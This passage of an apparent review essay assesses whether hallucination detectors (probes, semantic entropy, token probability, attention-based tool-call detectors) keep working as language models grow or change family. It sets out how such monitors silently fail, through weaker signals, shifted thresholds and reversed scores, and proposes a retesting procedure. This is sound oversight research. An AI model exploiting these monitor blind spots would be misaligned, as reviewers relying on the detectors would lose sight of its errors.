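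One study trained small models on invented biographies, varying how often a person's surname determined attributes such as birth city or employer. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most of them failed when a surname determined the attribute 90% of the time. Probes and measures of confidence both got worse. A model that relies on surnames answers questions about people who weren't in its training data with much the same confidence as questions about people who were.

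Wang and colleagues describe these errors as immune to scaling, which goes well beyond their evidence. Their comparison of sizes covered only models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and it measured how well models recalled facts and declined to answer, not how well detectors worked. They also looked for the effect in much larger models, using factual questions and counting how often the people and things in each question and answer appear together in Wikipedia. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 answered more consistently, and with higher stated confidence, when these appeared together more often. For two open-weight models of 20 and 30 billion parameters, most detectors were barely better than chance on the questions where they appeared together most often. Large models evidently have the problem too, but these results don't indicate that it grows with size.

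A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them in a new setting, such as a request written in a child's voice. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The certainty of Gemma 2 27B's errors was about the same as that of Gemma 2 9B's, and in some cases slightly higher. Comparing two sizes can't establish a trend, but this result counts against the idea that increasing model size alone removes such errors.

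*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of model sizes. The researchers asked post-trained models 3,000 short factual questions and examined the probabilities at the first token of each answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if the tokens that could begin a right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family.

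| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 2,298 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 | 1,131 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 | 2,158 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 | 879 |

The pattern resembles the one Tan and colleagues found. Errors in which the right answer did not appear at all fell by half or more, while commitment failures nearly doubled. Their share of all errors rose from 16% to 41% in Qwen and from 16% to 47% in Llama.

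However, about 80% of commitment failures are weak evidence that the model had the right answer available. In these cases only the first token matched the right answer, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" and the answer is Adam Smith. The high probability for "Adam" might have come entirely from Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this and focus on the stricter cases, where even the first token was wrong. These stricter cases rose from 2.9% to 6.0% of all errors in Qwen and from 3.3% to 10.2% in Llama.

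In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size, so larger size seems to increase a model's confidence in these errors only in combination with post-training.

Even 0.57 is far from certainty. In every strict case, the right answer's opening tokens have a combined probability of at least 0.2, so the chance that ten samples at a temperature of 1 all miss them is at most 0.8^10, or about 11%. Repeated sampling should therefore reveal some disagreement in most of these cases. Token probability is also of some use here. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the wrong first token had an average probability of 0.44, while the likeliest correct token averaged 0.78 in right answers that met the same 0.2 condition. Yeom and colleagues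 have shown that models make some errors more confidently as they get larger, but most of the strict cases are probably not self-consistent errors.

The most direct evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They sampled at least 30 answers per question and divided a model's error into bias, its tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among its answers. They then calculated the share of error due to variance, which is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors are all scatter.

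Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as models grew, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also found that errors in several frontier models became more scattered the longer a model reasoned before answering.

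These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' counts. SciQ and TriviaQA ask for short facts that need little reasoning, so they are nearer the easy end of the range. As models grow, their remaining errors on such questions may well be mostly consistent, while errors on hard problems continue to vary. On a frontier model, sample dispersion would then remain useful for long reasoning problems but lose much of its value for simple factual lookups. However, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so the variance they measured includes sensitivity to the prompt, which ordinary repeated sampling does not measure.

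### Fabrications that compound in long answers

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others, an effect that Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, it wrongly said no and supported this with the claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When they asked it separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no. Across three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false supporting claims when asked about them in a new conversation, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Most of these claims therefore came from staying consistent with a wrong answer rather than from missing knowledge.

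Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this compounding gets worse as models grow and that detectors based on a model's own uncertainty cannot see it. The argument starts by comparing a model with a stronger one, which serves as a reference. For each token x that the model might write next, the disagreement is

δ(x) = ln(model's probability of x / reference's probability of x)

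The bias is the average disagreement, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and measures how far the model is from the reference overall. The risk is the variance of the disagreement, which is large when some tokens the model might pick are much worse than others by the reference's standard. The average squared disagreement equals bias² + risk.

Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The disagreements are −0.59 and 1.61, so the bias is 0.51 and the risk is 1.21. If the reference had also given each token 0.5, the bias and the risk would both be zero. The model's own entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so a detector that reads only the model's probabilities cannot tell them apart, and can determine neither the bias nor the risk. Entropy and risk can still be correlated. Chakrabarti finds that both rise at the start of a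 fabrication, but entropy then halves within one token, while risk takes three to five.

As models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the risk's share of the total squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49%. Both the risk and the bias shrank, but the bias shrank faster.

To measure compounding in actual answers, Chakrabarti had Claude check the individual claims in long answers, using web searches for two of the three sets of prompts and a fixed collection of pages for the third. A statistical model then estimated the share of false or unsupported claims at the start and end of an answer. The main result is that the relative rise between the two grows with model size. The table gives final rates for the Qwen3 family, calculated by multiplying the starting rate by one plus the relative rise. It includes full figures for LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, but only the final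 rates for the other two sets.

| Qwen3 size (billions) | LongFact++, start | Relative rise | LongFact++, end | Biographies, end | Subjects from chat logs, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 99% | 92% |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 95% | 88% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 92% | 82% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 69% | 87% |
| 14 | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 36% | 70% |
| 32 | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 45% | 85% |

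On LongFact++, the relative rise is eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest, yet only 28% of the biggest model's claims are false at the end of its answers, compared with 72% for the smallest. The biographies show a similar improvement with size, apart from an increase between the two largest models that is well within the margin of error. On the subjects from chat logs, however, the largest model starts at 45%, compared with 89% for the smallest, but ends at 85%, barely better than the smallest. This is the most worrying result in the table, although it is based on only 48 subjects.

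The relative measure also exaggerates the trend. Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, compares the 1.7- and 32-billion-parameter models on biographies. The smaller model starts with 90% of its claims false, so its error rate could not rise by more than 11% in relative terms. Odds have no such ceiling. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim is false grow over the course of an answer by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest model, 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models still degrade faster on this measure, but most of the increase occurs between the smallest model and the 4-billion-parameter one.

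The same problem affects the link between successive fabrications. The next table covers only answers that contain both true and false claims, which partly controls for subjects a model has no information about.

| Qwen3 size (billions) | Next claim false after a true one | Next claim false after a false one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
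| 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises at every step, but from 1.7 billion parameters upwards the difference is always 20 or 21 percentage points. A fabrication multiplies the odds of another by 1.4 on the smallest model and by 2.3 to 2.5 on the other three. The compounding persists as models improve but doesn't get much stronger.

Neighbouring claims may both be false because the model knows little about that part of the subject. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used the stronger model to steer generation, reducing the risk at selected tokens while keeping the bias constant. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. The result supports a causal role for the model's choice among tokens, but the reductions are an upper limit for such steering, because the method needs the stronger model's probabilities during generation and Chakrabarti chose the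 best setting for each model afterwards.

Unlike the preceding evidence, the next test concerns detection. It applied semantic entropy to false claims, sampling 25 answers to each prompt, and compared the first fabrication in a run with those that directly followed it.

| Qwen3 size (billions) | Entropy, first fabrication (nats) | Entropy, follow-on fabrications (nats) | Difference | Follow-on share of these fabrications |
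|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.264 | 0.101 | 86% |
| 1.7 | 0.296 | 0.204 | 0.092 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.306 | 0.203 | 0.102 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.255 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 69% |

Follow-on fabrications have about 30% lower entropy than first ones, and they outnumber them at every model size. Semantic entropy should therefore work better on the first false claim in a long answer than on later ones. But the difference in entropy is about the same at 0.6 billion parameters as at 8 billion, and follow-on fabrications become a smaller share of the total as models grow. Because small models show the same weakness, a developer could discover it there.

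Entropy also falls with model size for both kinds of fabrication, which could be read as growing confidence in false claims. Whether this makes detection harder depends on the entropy of true claims, which Chakrabarti does not report. The scoring method could also lower the entropy of follow-on claims. It sorts the sampled answers by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. If follow-on claims are more obscure, most of the other answers won't mention them and will be sorted as "neither", which produces low entropy even if the model isn't confident.

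One result suggests a blind spot that grows with model size. Chakrabarti identified a state in which the model's entropy is low but the risk is high, and measured how often the model was in that state between a false claim and the next claim. The 14-billion-parameter model was in it 40% of the time when the next claim was also false and 23% when it was true. For the 8-billion model, the figures were 44% and 38%, and for the 1.7-billion model there was almost no difference. The trend depends heavily on one model and 178 pairs of claims.

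The argument also applies only to detectors that use nothing but the model's own probabilities. A probe learns from labels, which bring in outside information about what is true. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests the even simpler approach of asking the model about each claim in its answer in a new conversation, where the earlier mistake can't influence the reply.

### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

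The simplest warning sign is a refusal to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that this sign was disappearing. The study compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks ranging from addition to graduate-level science, and sorted their responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses were refusals, excuses and text that did not answer the question.

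Post-trained models avoided questions much less often than base models and gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Base models trained with more compute gave a larger share of wrong answers, because avoidance fell faster than accuracy improved. The volunteers who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, so human review did not make up for the drop in avoidance.

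However, much of the avoidance in the early models was accidental. They often produced text that made no sense as an answer, which protected users from error but was not a sign that the models had detected gaps in their knowledge. Tao and colleagues found the same artifact when muddled responses from small models were mistaken for expressions of doubt. When post-trained models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they did not know, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress. The newest model in their study dates from 2023, and they excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

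Later studies have not found a consistent relationship between size and refusals. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, and found no improvement with scale. Models that gave more correct answers abstained more reliably on mathematics problems with missing information, but less reliably on questions about events after the end of their training data. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), however, reports that larger reasoning models tend to abstain better.

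Training appears to matter more than size in whether a model declines to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that post-trained models did not improve steadily with size. It also used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model when to decline, and that model matched or beat much larger ones on unanswerable questions. The drop in refusals that Zhou and colleagues observed may therefore be due more to what developers chose to reward than to model size.

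## The case that every detector must be tested again on the model it will watch

The optimistic and pessimistic views both rely on a trend across model sizes. On the third view, no such trend is reliable enough to replace a test on the model being monitored. That model differs from the ones in published studies in more than size. It may have a different architecture (the layout of its layers and how they pass information along), come from another family, have been trained differently, or do a different kind of work. If any of these differences affects a detector's performance as much as size does, an operator can't tell from the size trend whether the detector works on that model.

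A detector can perform much worse when the task changes. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual units inside five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each classifier was trained to predict wrong answers in one of six domains, including trivia, law, finance and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563 in the others, a loss of 0.22. Wu and Wei's probes on the truth task gained only about 0.12 between the smallest Qwen2.5 model and the largest, though the comparison is rough because the detectors differ. The domains also differ in format as well as subject. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a phrase, and the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw.

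Model families also differ, as the uneven slopes of Wu and Wei's scaling laws showed. Moving a trained detector between families is even riskier. *CHORD* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which three kinds of probe did well on the model that supplied their training data but fell close to chance on other models. *HALT* (2026), a detector that reads the sequence of token probabilities in an answer, has the same limitation because patterns of uncertainty differ between families. Its developers recommend training a new detector for each model, which takes minutes on a single graphics card.

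Some evidence points the other way. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) moved a detector between three open-weight models without retraining it, and it beat the new model's own confidence in 17 of 18 cases. When the dataset changed as well, the detector no longer did better on average. Retrained probes can also perform very consistently. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the AUROC stayed between 0.937 and 0.963 across three models and three datasets. However, the models were all of similar size, and the probes were tested on texts supplied to the model.

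The case for retesting is strongest when an operator moves a detector to a new model unchanged. It is weaker for a simple probe retrained on the new model, but retraining requires labelled examples from that model, and an operator who has those can run the test with little extra work.

### Hallucinated tool calls

The most direct support for the third view seems to come from a study of AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a payment system or a database. A hallucinated call names the wrong function or passes it the wrong values, such as the wrong account for a transfer. The call can still be well formed, and the software may execute it before anyone checks it. Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors for these errors on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*

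One of Noël and colleagues' three detectors is a probe that reads activations at the function name, the values passed to the function and the closing bracket. The other two use attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. The researchers treat each layer's weights as links in a network and compute five measures of it, including how well connected it is. They hypothesise that hallucinated calls come with more fragmented networks. The layerwise detector gives a classifier the measures from every layer separately. The trajectory detector summarises how each measure changes from layer to layer.

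For each model, the researchers used 750 to 1,000 tool calls, labelled them by automatically comparing each with the correct call, and kept 15% for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Model | Activation probe | Layerwise attention | Attention trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
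| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

Noël and colleagues conclude that the best detector changes with model size: the activation probe up to 2 billion parameters, the layerwise detector at 3 billion, the trajectory detector at 8 billion, and the layerwise detector again at 14 billion. If so, a developer who chose a detector on a small model could choose the wrong one for a larger model, and would have no steady trend to extrapolate from.

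The evidence for this crossover is thin. At 3 billion parameters, the layerwise detector leads only on Llama, while the activation probe is ahead on Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-4 Mini. The results at 8 and 14 billion parameters come from one model each. Noël and colleagues also ran the 14-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so size is not the only thing that changed.

The test sets are also small, at about 110 to 150 calls per model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trajectory detector's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.831 to 0.935 and the activation probe's from 0.778 to 0.911. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both detectors score the same calls, but Noël and colleagues give no interval for the difference itself.

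A second experiment in the same paper shows how unstable the numbers are. It used only the three Llama models, with about 437 calls for each, of which about 66 were in the test set. The activation probe's AUROC on the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.848 to 0.916. Noël and colleagues attribute the change to the smaller sample, but they had also switched that model to its 4-bit form. Either way, the shift of 0.068 is larger than the 0.040 gap between the best and worst detectors on that model in the main table.

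The crossover also disappears in the second experiment, where the activation probe wins at all three sizes.

| Model | Activation probe | Layerwise attention | Attention trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

The attention detectors were at a disadvantage in this experiment because they received data from only eight layers. Even so, the layerwise detector improved by 0.17 from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter one, whereas in the main comparison it got worse by 0.09 between the same two models.

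The three Llama models in the second table were trained differently, so the table does not prove that size alone improves the attention detectors. Noël and colleagues read it that way because they take the models to share a design and a training recipe. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement, its engineers made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning (cutting parts out of) Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three. They then trained the smaller models to match the token probabilities of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, a technique called distillation. This is a guess, but distillation might explain why the activation probe already does so well at 1 billion parameters, since the small model learned from the outputs of much larger ones.

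A test on a second, harder set of tool calls gives the crossover some support. The activation probe and the layerwise detector scored about the same on Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.898 and 0.894, but on Llama 3.1 8B they scored 0.679 and 0.842. The intervals still overlap. The activation probe quite possibly weakens on the larger Llama model, but the sequence of winners at 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters could easily be noise.

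The failure on Phi-4 Mini is better evidence for the third view. The trajectory detector had an AUROC of at least 0.856 on the other six models but only 0.432 on Phi-4 Mini, with an interval from 0.327 to 0.543, so it had no usable signal there. Noël and colleagues blame grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several of a layer's attention units share part of their data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card lists the same design for all Llama 3.2 models, and the detector works on those. An operator who knew Phi-4 Mini's size and attention design would have had no good reason to expect the failure, which only testing revealed.

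Small samples also undermine the evidence that detector rankings change between models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, using 200 trivia questions. The detectors' ranking nearly reversed between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But the models answered only 12 and 5 questions correctly, so each AUROC compares wrong answers with only a handful of right ones. Four detectors also have only 24 possible orders, and one in six of those would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower with the first model's ranking.

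### The effect of size, method and direction

The broadest comparison of models found that size made little difference. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) took 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and marked each name, date and other unit of meaning as supported or hallucinated, which gave 18,785 labelled units. It then computed five scores from the probabilities that each of 17 open-weight models, up to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, assigned to the text.

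The choice of score mattered most. On Llama 3 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 for plain token probability to 0.78 for Focus, a score that concentrates on key words and carries uncertainty forward from earlier ones. Using a larger model from the same family usually improved the AUROC by less than 0.01. The exception in *HalluEntity* was Gemma 2, where the AUROC for Focus was 0.12 higher on the 27-billion-parameter model than on the 9-billion-parameter one.

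This result has two limits. The models were reading ChatGPT's text, so the experiment measures how well one model can check another and can't show whether a model's own errors become easier or harder to detect as it grows. It also covers only signals based on token probabilities. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which used activations, found that the size of the reading model did matter. Within these limits, Yeh and colleagues' finding counts against the strict form of the third view, because if most models give nearly the same result, a test on one is evidence about the others. But Gemma was an exception, and an operator relying on the average would have missed it.

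More seriously, a detector may tend to rate wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. Cherif reports this for three of the six detectors in *HalluScan*, which tested four small models on 150 questions each. The three were semantic entropy, a language model acting as judge, and a method that checks claims against retrieved documents. Cherif suggests that semantic entropy ranks answers this way because small models repeat the same popular misconception when they are wrong but phrase right answers in various ways.

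Cherif dealt with the problem by reversing all three scores, from s to 1 − s, on every model and dataset. This changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A, so readers can recover the original values from the published ones.

| Detector, all answers pooled | AUROC as published, after reversal | AUROC before reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| Language model as judge | 0.510 | 0.490 |
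| Check against retrieved documents | 0.454 | 0.546 |

Before the reversal, the first two detectors were barely below chance and the third was slightly above it, so in the pooled data all three had almost no signal in either direction. Larger reversals appear in some subsets. For example, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.30 on commonsense questions, but that subset contains only five wrong answers, all from one model.

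The correction did not transfer between models. On Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy scored 0.307 on one set of questions and 0.385 on another after the reversal, which means it had scored 0.693 and 0.615 before. The detector had been working properly on this model until the correction reversed it. *HalluScan* is therefore weak evidence that detectors generally reverse on small models, and much better evidence that an operator has to check a score's direction on each model.

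### Three ways to fail on a new model

Developers test oversight tools on cheap models because those are available, but they need the tools most on models that do consequential work. If a detector fails on those models, the operator may be worse off than with no detector, because people tend to check an answer less carefully when a monitor has passed it. Some kinds of failure are easier to notice than others.

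A detector with a weaker signal still ranks wrong answers above right ones, but less often. In an extreme case, the trajectory detector lost its signal on Phi-4 Mini, and no choice of threshold can restore it.

A detector's threshold has shifted when it still ranks answers well but its scores have moved, so the old cut-off flags too many answers or too few. *HALMES* (2026) moved detectors between two models that process images as well as text. The AUROC fell from above 0.90 to 0.80 in one direction and 0.86 in the other, and the detectors now flagged about 34% of hallucination-free passages as hallucinations. Here the signal weakened and the threshold also shifted. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that its default cut-off worked poorly for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. The F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.40 for these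 models and 0.76 overall. Part of that gap would exist even if the detector were perfectly stable, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when hallucinations are rare.

A reversed score means that right answers look more suspicious than wrong ones. Noël and colleagues found a clear case with one of their simpler detectors, which samples five tool calls and measures how well they agree. On Gemma 4 2B, the calls agreed more when they were wrong, so treating disagreement as the warning sign would give an AUROC of 0.18. The same detector was at chance on the Llama and Qwen models. Token probabilities also gave a reversed score on Phi-4 14B, with an AUROC of 0.35.

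Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that a detection score reversed direction between model families. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents found by a search. Shen's score measures how closely the sentences of an answer resemble those documents, assuming that a poor match suggests a hallucination. That assumption held, on average, for three Llama 2 models. For Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hallucinated answers matched the documents slightly better than sound ones did. In one case, GPT-4 added an unsupported claim about cleaning a laptop keyboard, but worded it so closely to the source that the answer got the highest possible score. Most of these differences are tiny, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.54. Only GPT-3.5, at 0.244, shows a strong reversal, and its test set has only about 11 hallucinated answers. The direction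 can also depend on the type of error. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) describes scores that rise with the severity of factual errors but perform far below chance on another type of hallucination.

An operator would notice some detector failures but not others. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the operator expects the detector to flag about 100.

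| State of the detector | Answers flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as it did in validation | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| Shifted threshold | 10 | 8 (80%) | 92 of 990 (9.3%) |
| Weaker signal | 100 | 20 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |
| Reversed score | 100 | 2 (2%) | 98 of 900 (10.9%) |

The shifted threshold is the easiest to notice because the number of alarms falls from 100 to 10. Even then, an operator who has just moved to a better model may take the drop as a sign that it makes fewer errors. The weaker signal and the reversed score can leave the number of alarms unchanged. If the score is reversed and reviewers check only the flagged answers, they will find that 98% are correct, which makes the model look accurate. They can see the failure only if they also check a random sample of the answers that the detector passed. Errors should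 be much more common among the flagged answers than among the rest, but with a reversed score they are less common.

The reversed score is therefore the most dangerous failure in practice, because it directs people's attention away from the errors. It is also the easiest to fix once someone has found it. A weaker signal is probably more common, and it requires a different detector.

### The sizes of the tested models

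Many of the main studies tested their detectors on models far smaller than a frontier model. The sizes of most closed models are unknown, so the table uses an older model for comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta in 2024 called the first open frontier-level model. The last column shows how many times as large it is as the largest model of known size in each study.

| Study | Detector or signal | Largest model tested (billions of parameters) | 405 billion as a multiple |
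|---|---|---|---|
| Cherif | Six detectors | 3 | 135 |
| Mittal and Mittal | Four detectors | 3 | 135 |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Probe | about 7 | 58 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Classifier on individual units | 8 | 51 |
| Chakrabarti | Semantic entropy | 8 | 51 |
| Noël and colleagues | Activation and attention detectors | 14 | 29 |
| Tan and colleagues | Five detectors, split by type of error | 14 | 29 |
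| Farquhar and colleagues | Semantic entropy | 70 | 6 |
| Wu and Wei | Probes | 72 | 6 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Reasoning text and stated confidence | 120 | 3 |
| Tao and colleagues | Token probability, stated confidence, hedging | 671 | 0.6 |

Tao and colleagues tested confidence signals at frontier scale. Their study and the one by Farquhar and colleagues both included closed models. The largest model in the studies of activations has 72 billion parameters.

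Some studies of small models make predictions about larger ones. Noël and colleagues suggest that their layerwise detector "may lead at 70B+", which extends a pattern that is uncertain even at 14 billion parameters. They also write that operators of Llama-class models "can expect increasing returns from spectral methods", meaning their attention detectors, "as they scale up". That prediction is based on three models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Cherif is more careful, warning in the limitations section of *HalluScan* that the results may not extend to models of 7 billion parameters or more, which may make "potentially fewer knowledge-gap errors but more subtle reasoning failures".

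### What a sound test looks like

Researchers who work on small models can fairly reply that these models allow controlled experiments that are impractical on large ones. Wang and colleagues' experiment on misleading surnames, for example, required training models from scratch, and no one can retrain a frontier model several times to settle such a question. Wu and Wei trained 7,200 probes to derive their scaling laws. Experiments like these can identify why a detector works and what might break it. They can also forecast its performance on a larger model in the same family, as Wu and Wei's did.

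The reply is a convincing defence of small-model research, but a detector still needs to be tested on the model that the operator will monitor. A sound procedure would include both small-model research and this test. It would start with several sizes of one model family, ideally with the same training and numerical precision. By that standard, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B are not a clean comparison. The sizes should also span a factor of about ten, the range that Wu and Wei needed for stable estimates.

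The researchers would then write down a prediction for the target model before testing it, as Wu and Wei did for each larger model. The prediction must be specific enough that the results could prove it wrong. Mittal and Mittal also predicted in advance that, on at least half of their models, a simple word-overlap score would fall inside the confidence interval of a more complex detector. Some of their intervals were as wide as 0.36, so the prediction was very likely to come true even if the simple score was poor.

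The final step is to test the detector on the target model's own answers to the kind of question it will face in use. Researchers should use one set of labelled answers to set the score's direction and threshold, and a separate set to measure performance. They should also report results for each model separately, because pooling can hide a reversal. Shen's score had an AUROC of 0.244 on GPT-3.5, but the pooled AUROC of 0.556 looked like a uniformly weak signal. When comparing two detectors on the same answers, researchers should also calculate the uncertainty of the difference in performance.

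*PARALLAX* (2026), an audit of hallucination benchmarks that includes tests on Llama 3.3 70B, applies three checks to any AUROC above 0.85. It resamples the test set for a confidence interval and does not count the result as reliably high if the lower end is below 0.80. It shuffles the labels 30 times and scores the detector on each shuffle, which should give about 0.5 if the test is sound. It also compares the detector with a baseline that sees only the text, and treats a lead of less than 0.05 as a sign that the detector may be relying on the wording.

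Collecting enough labelled errors is likely to be the largest task in retesting a detector. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 measured on 60 wrong and 60 right answers has a margin of error of about ±0.07. Reducing that to ±0.03 takes about 320 of each. If the target model gets 5% of its questions wrong, someone has to check about 6,400 answers to find 320 errors. For a small model that is wrong half the time, checking about 640 answers is enough, which is one more reason researchers prefer small models.

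## Whether a probe that can judge statements can also catch a model's own errors

Wu and Wei derived the scaling laws behind the optimistic view from sentences they supplied, half of which were made false by swapping the answer. In use, however, a detector is applied to answers the model wrote itself. The model produced each answer because it scored it above the alternatives, so when an answer is false, the model has scored it above the correct one.

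A random swap rarely produces that kind of falsehood. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, make this objection to Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, which includes the claim that zebras get around by flying. They also retrained Azaria and Mitchell's probes and got nearly the same results, including on 245 sentences written by one of the models, OPT-6.7B. On those sentences, the AUROC was 0.77 at the last of the model's 32 layers and 0.72 at layer 20. On sentences supplied to the model, layer 20 had been the best and the last layer among the worst, so a developer who used those sentences to choose a layer would have picked a worse one for the model's own sentences. When Servedio and colleagues built more realistic test sets from a model's answers to questions, they found it was still difficult to get probes to generalize to them.

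The difficulty probably comes from which falsehoods the data contain, since how they are presented seems to matter little. In early experiments for *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but do not always output, a probe did about equally well whether the text presented an answer as the model's own or asked the model to verify it.

### Known, unknown and wrongly learned facts

Whether supplied statements are easier or harder to judge than a model's own answers depends on what the model has learned about the fact.

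| The model's state | Supplied true and false versions | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | The true version stands out | Usually right |
| Has not learned it | Neither version stands out | Usually wrong, with signs of guessing |
| Has learned something false | The learned falsehood looks true | Wrong, with signs of recall |

When a model doesn't know a fact, a probe can judge the model's own answer more easily than a statement supplied to it. If the model has no information about a man, the probe can't determine whether a statement about which army he served in is true, but it may be able to detect that the model is guessing when it answers. If the model has learned something false, its activations may look the same as when it recalls something true.

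Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 questions about facts such as birthplaces. When a model recalls a fact, its early layers gather information about the subject, its middle layers pass that information to the last token of the question, and its upper layers extract the answer. The researchers blocked the path from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if this change was larger than the average for right answers. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city strongly linked with him. They called all other wrong answers unassociated errors, such as a model giving Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no information about.

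They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from right answers. The table compares the AUROC of the last-token probe with that of the answer's token probability.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Errors from ignorance can be detected because little information about the subject reaches the last token. The activations there are closer to what the question's wording alone would produce, so they are similar across subjects. Neither associated errors nor right answers show this pattern.

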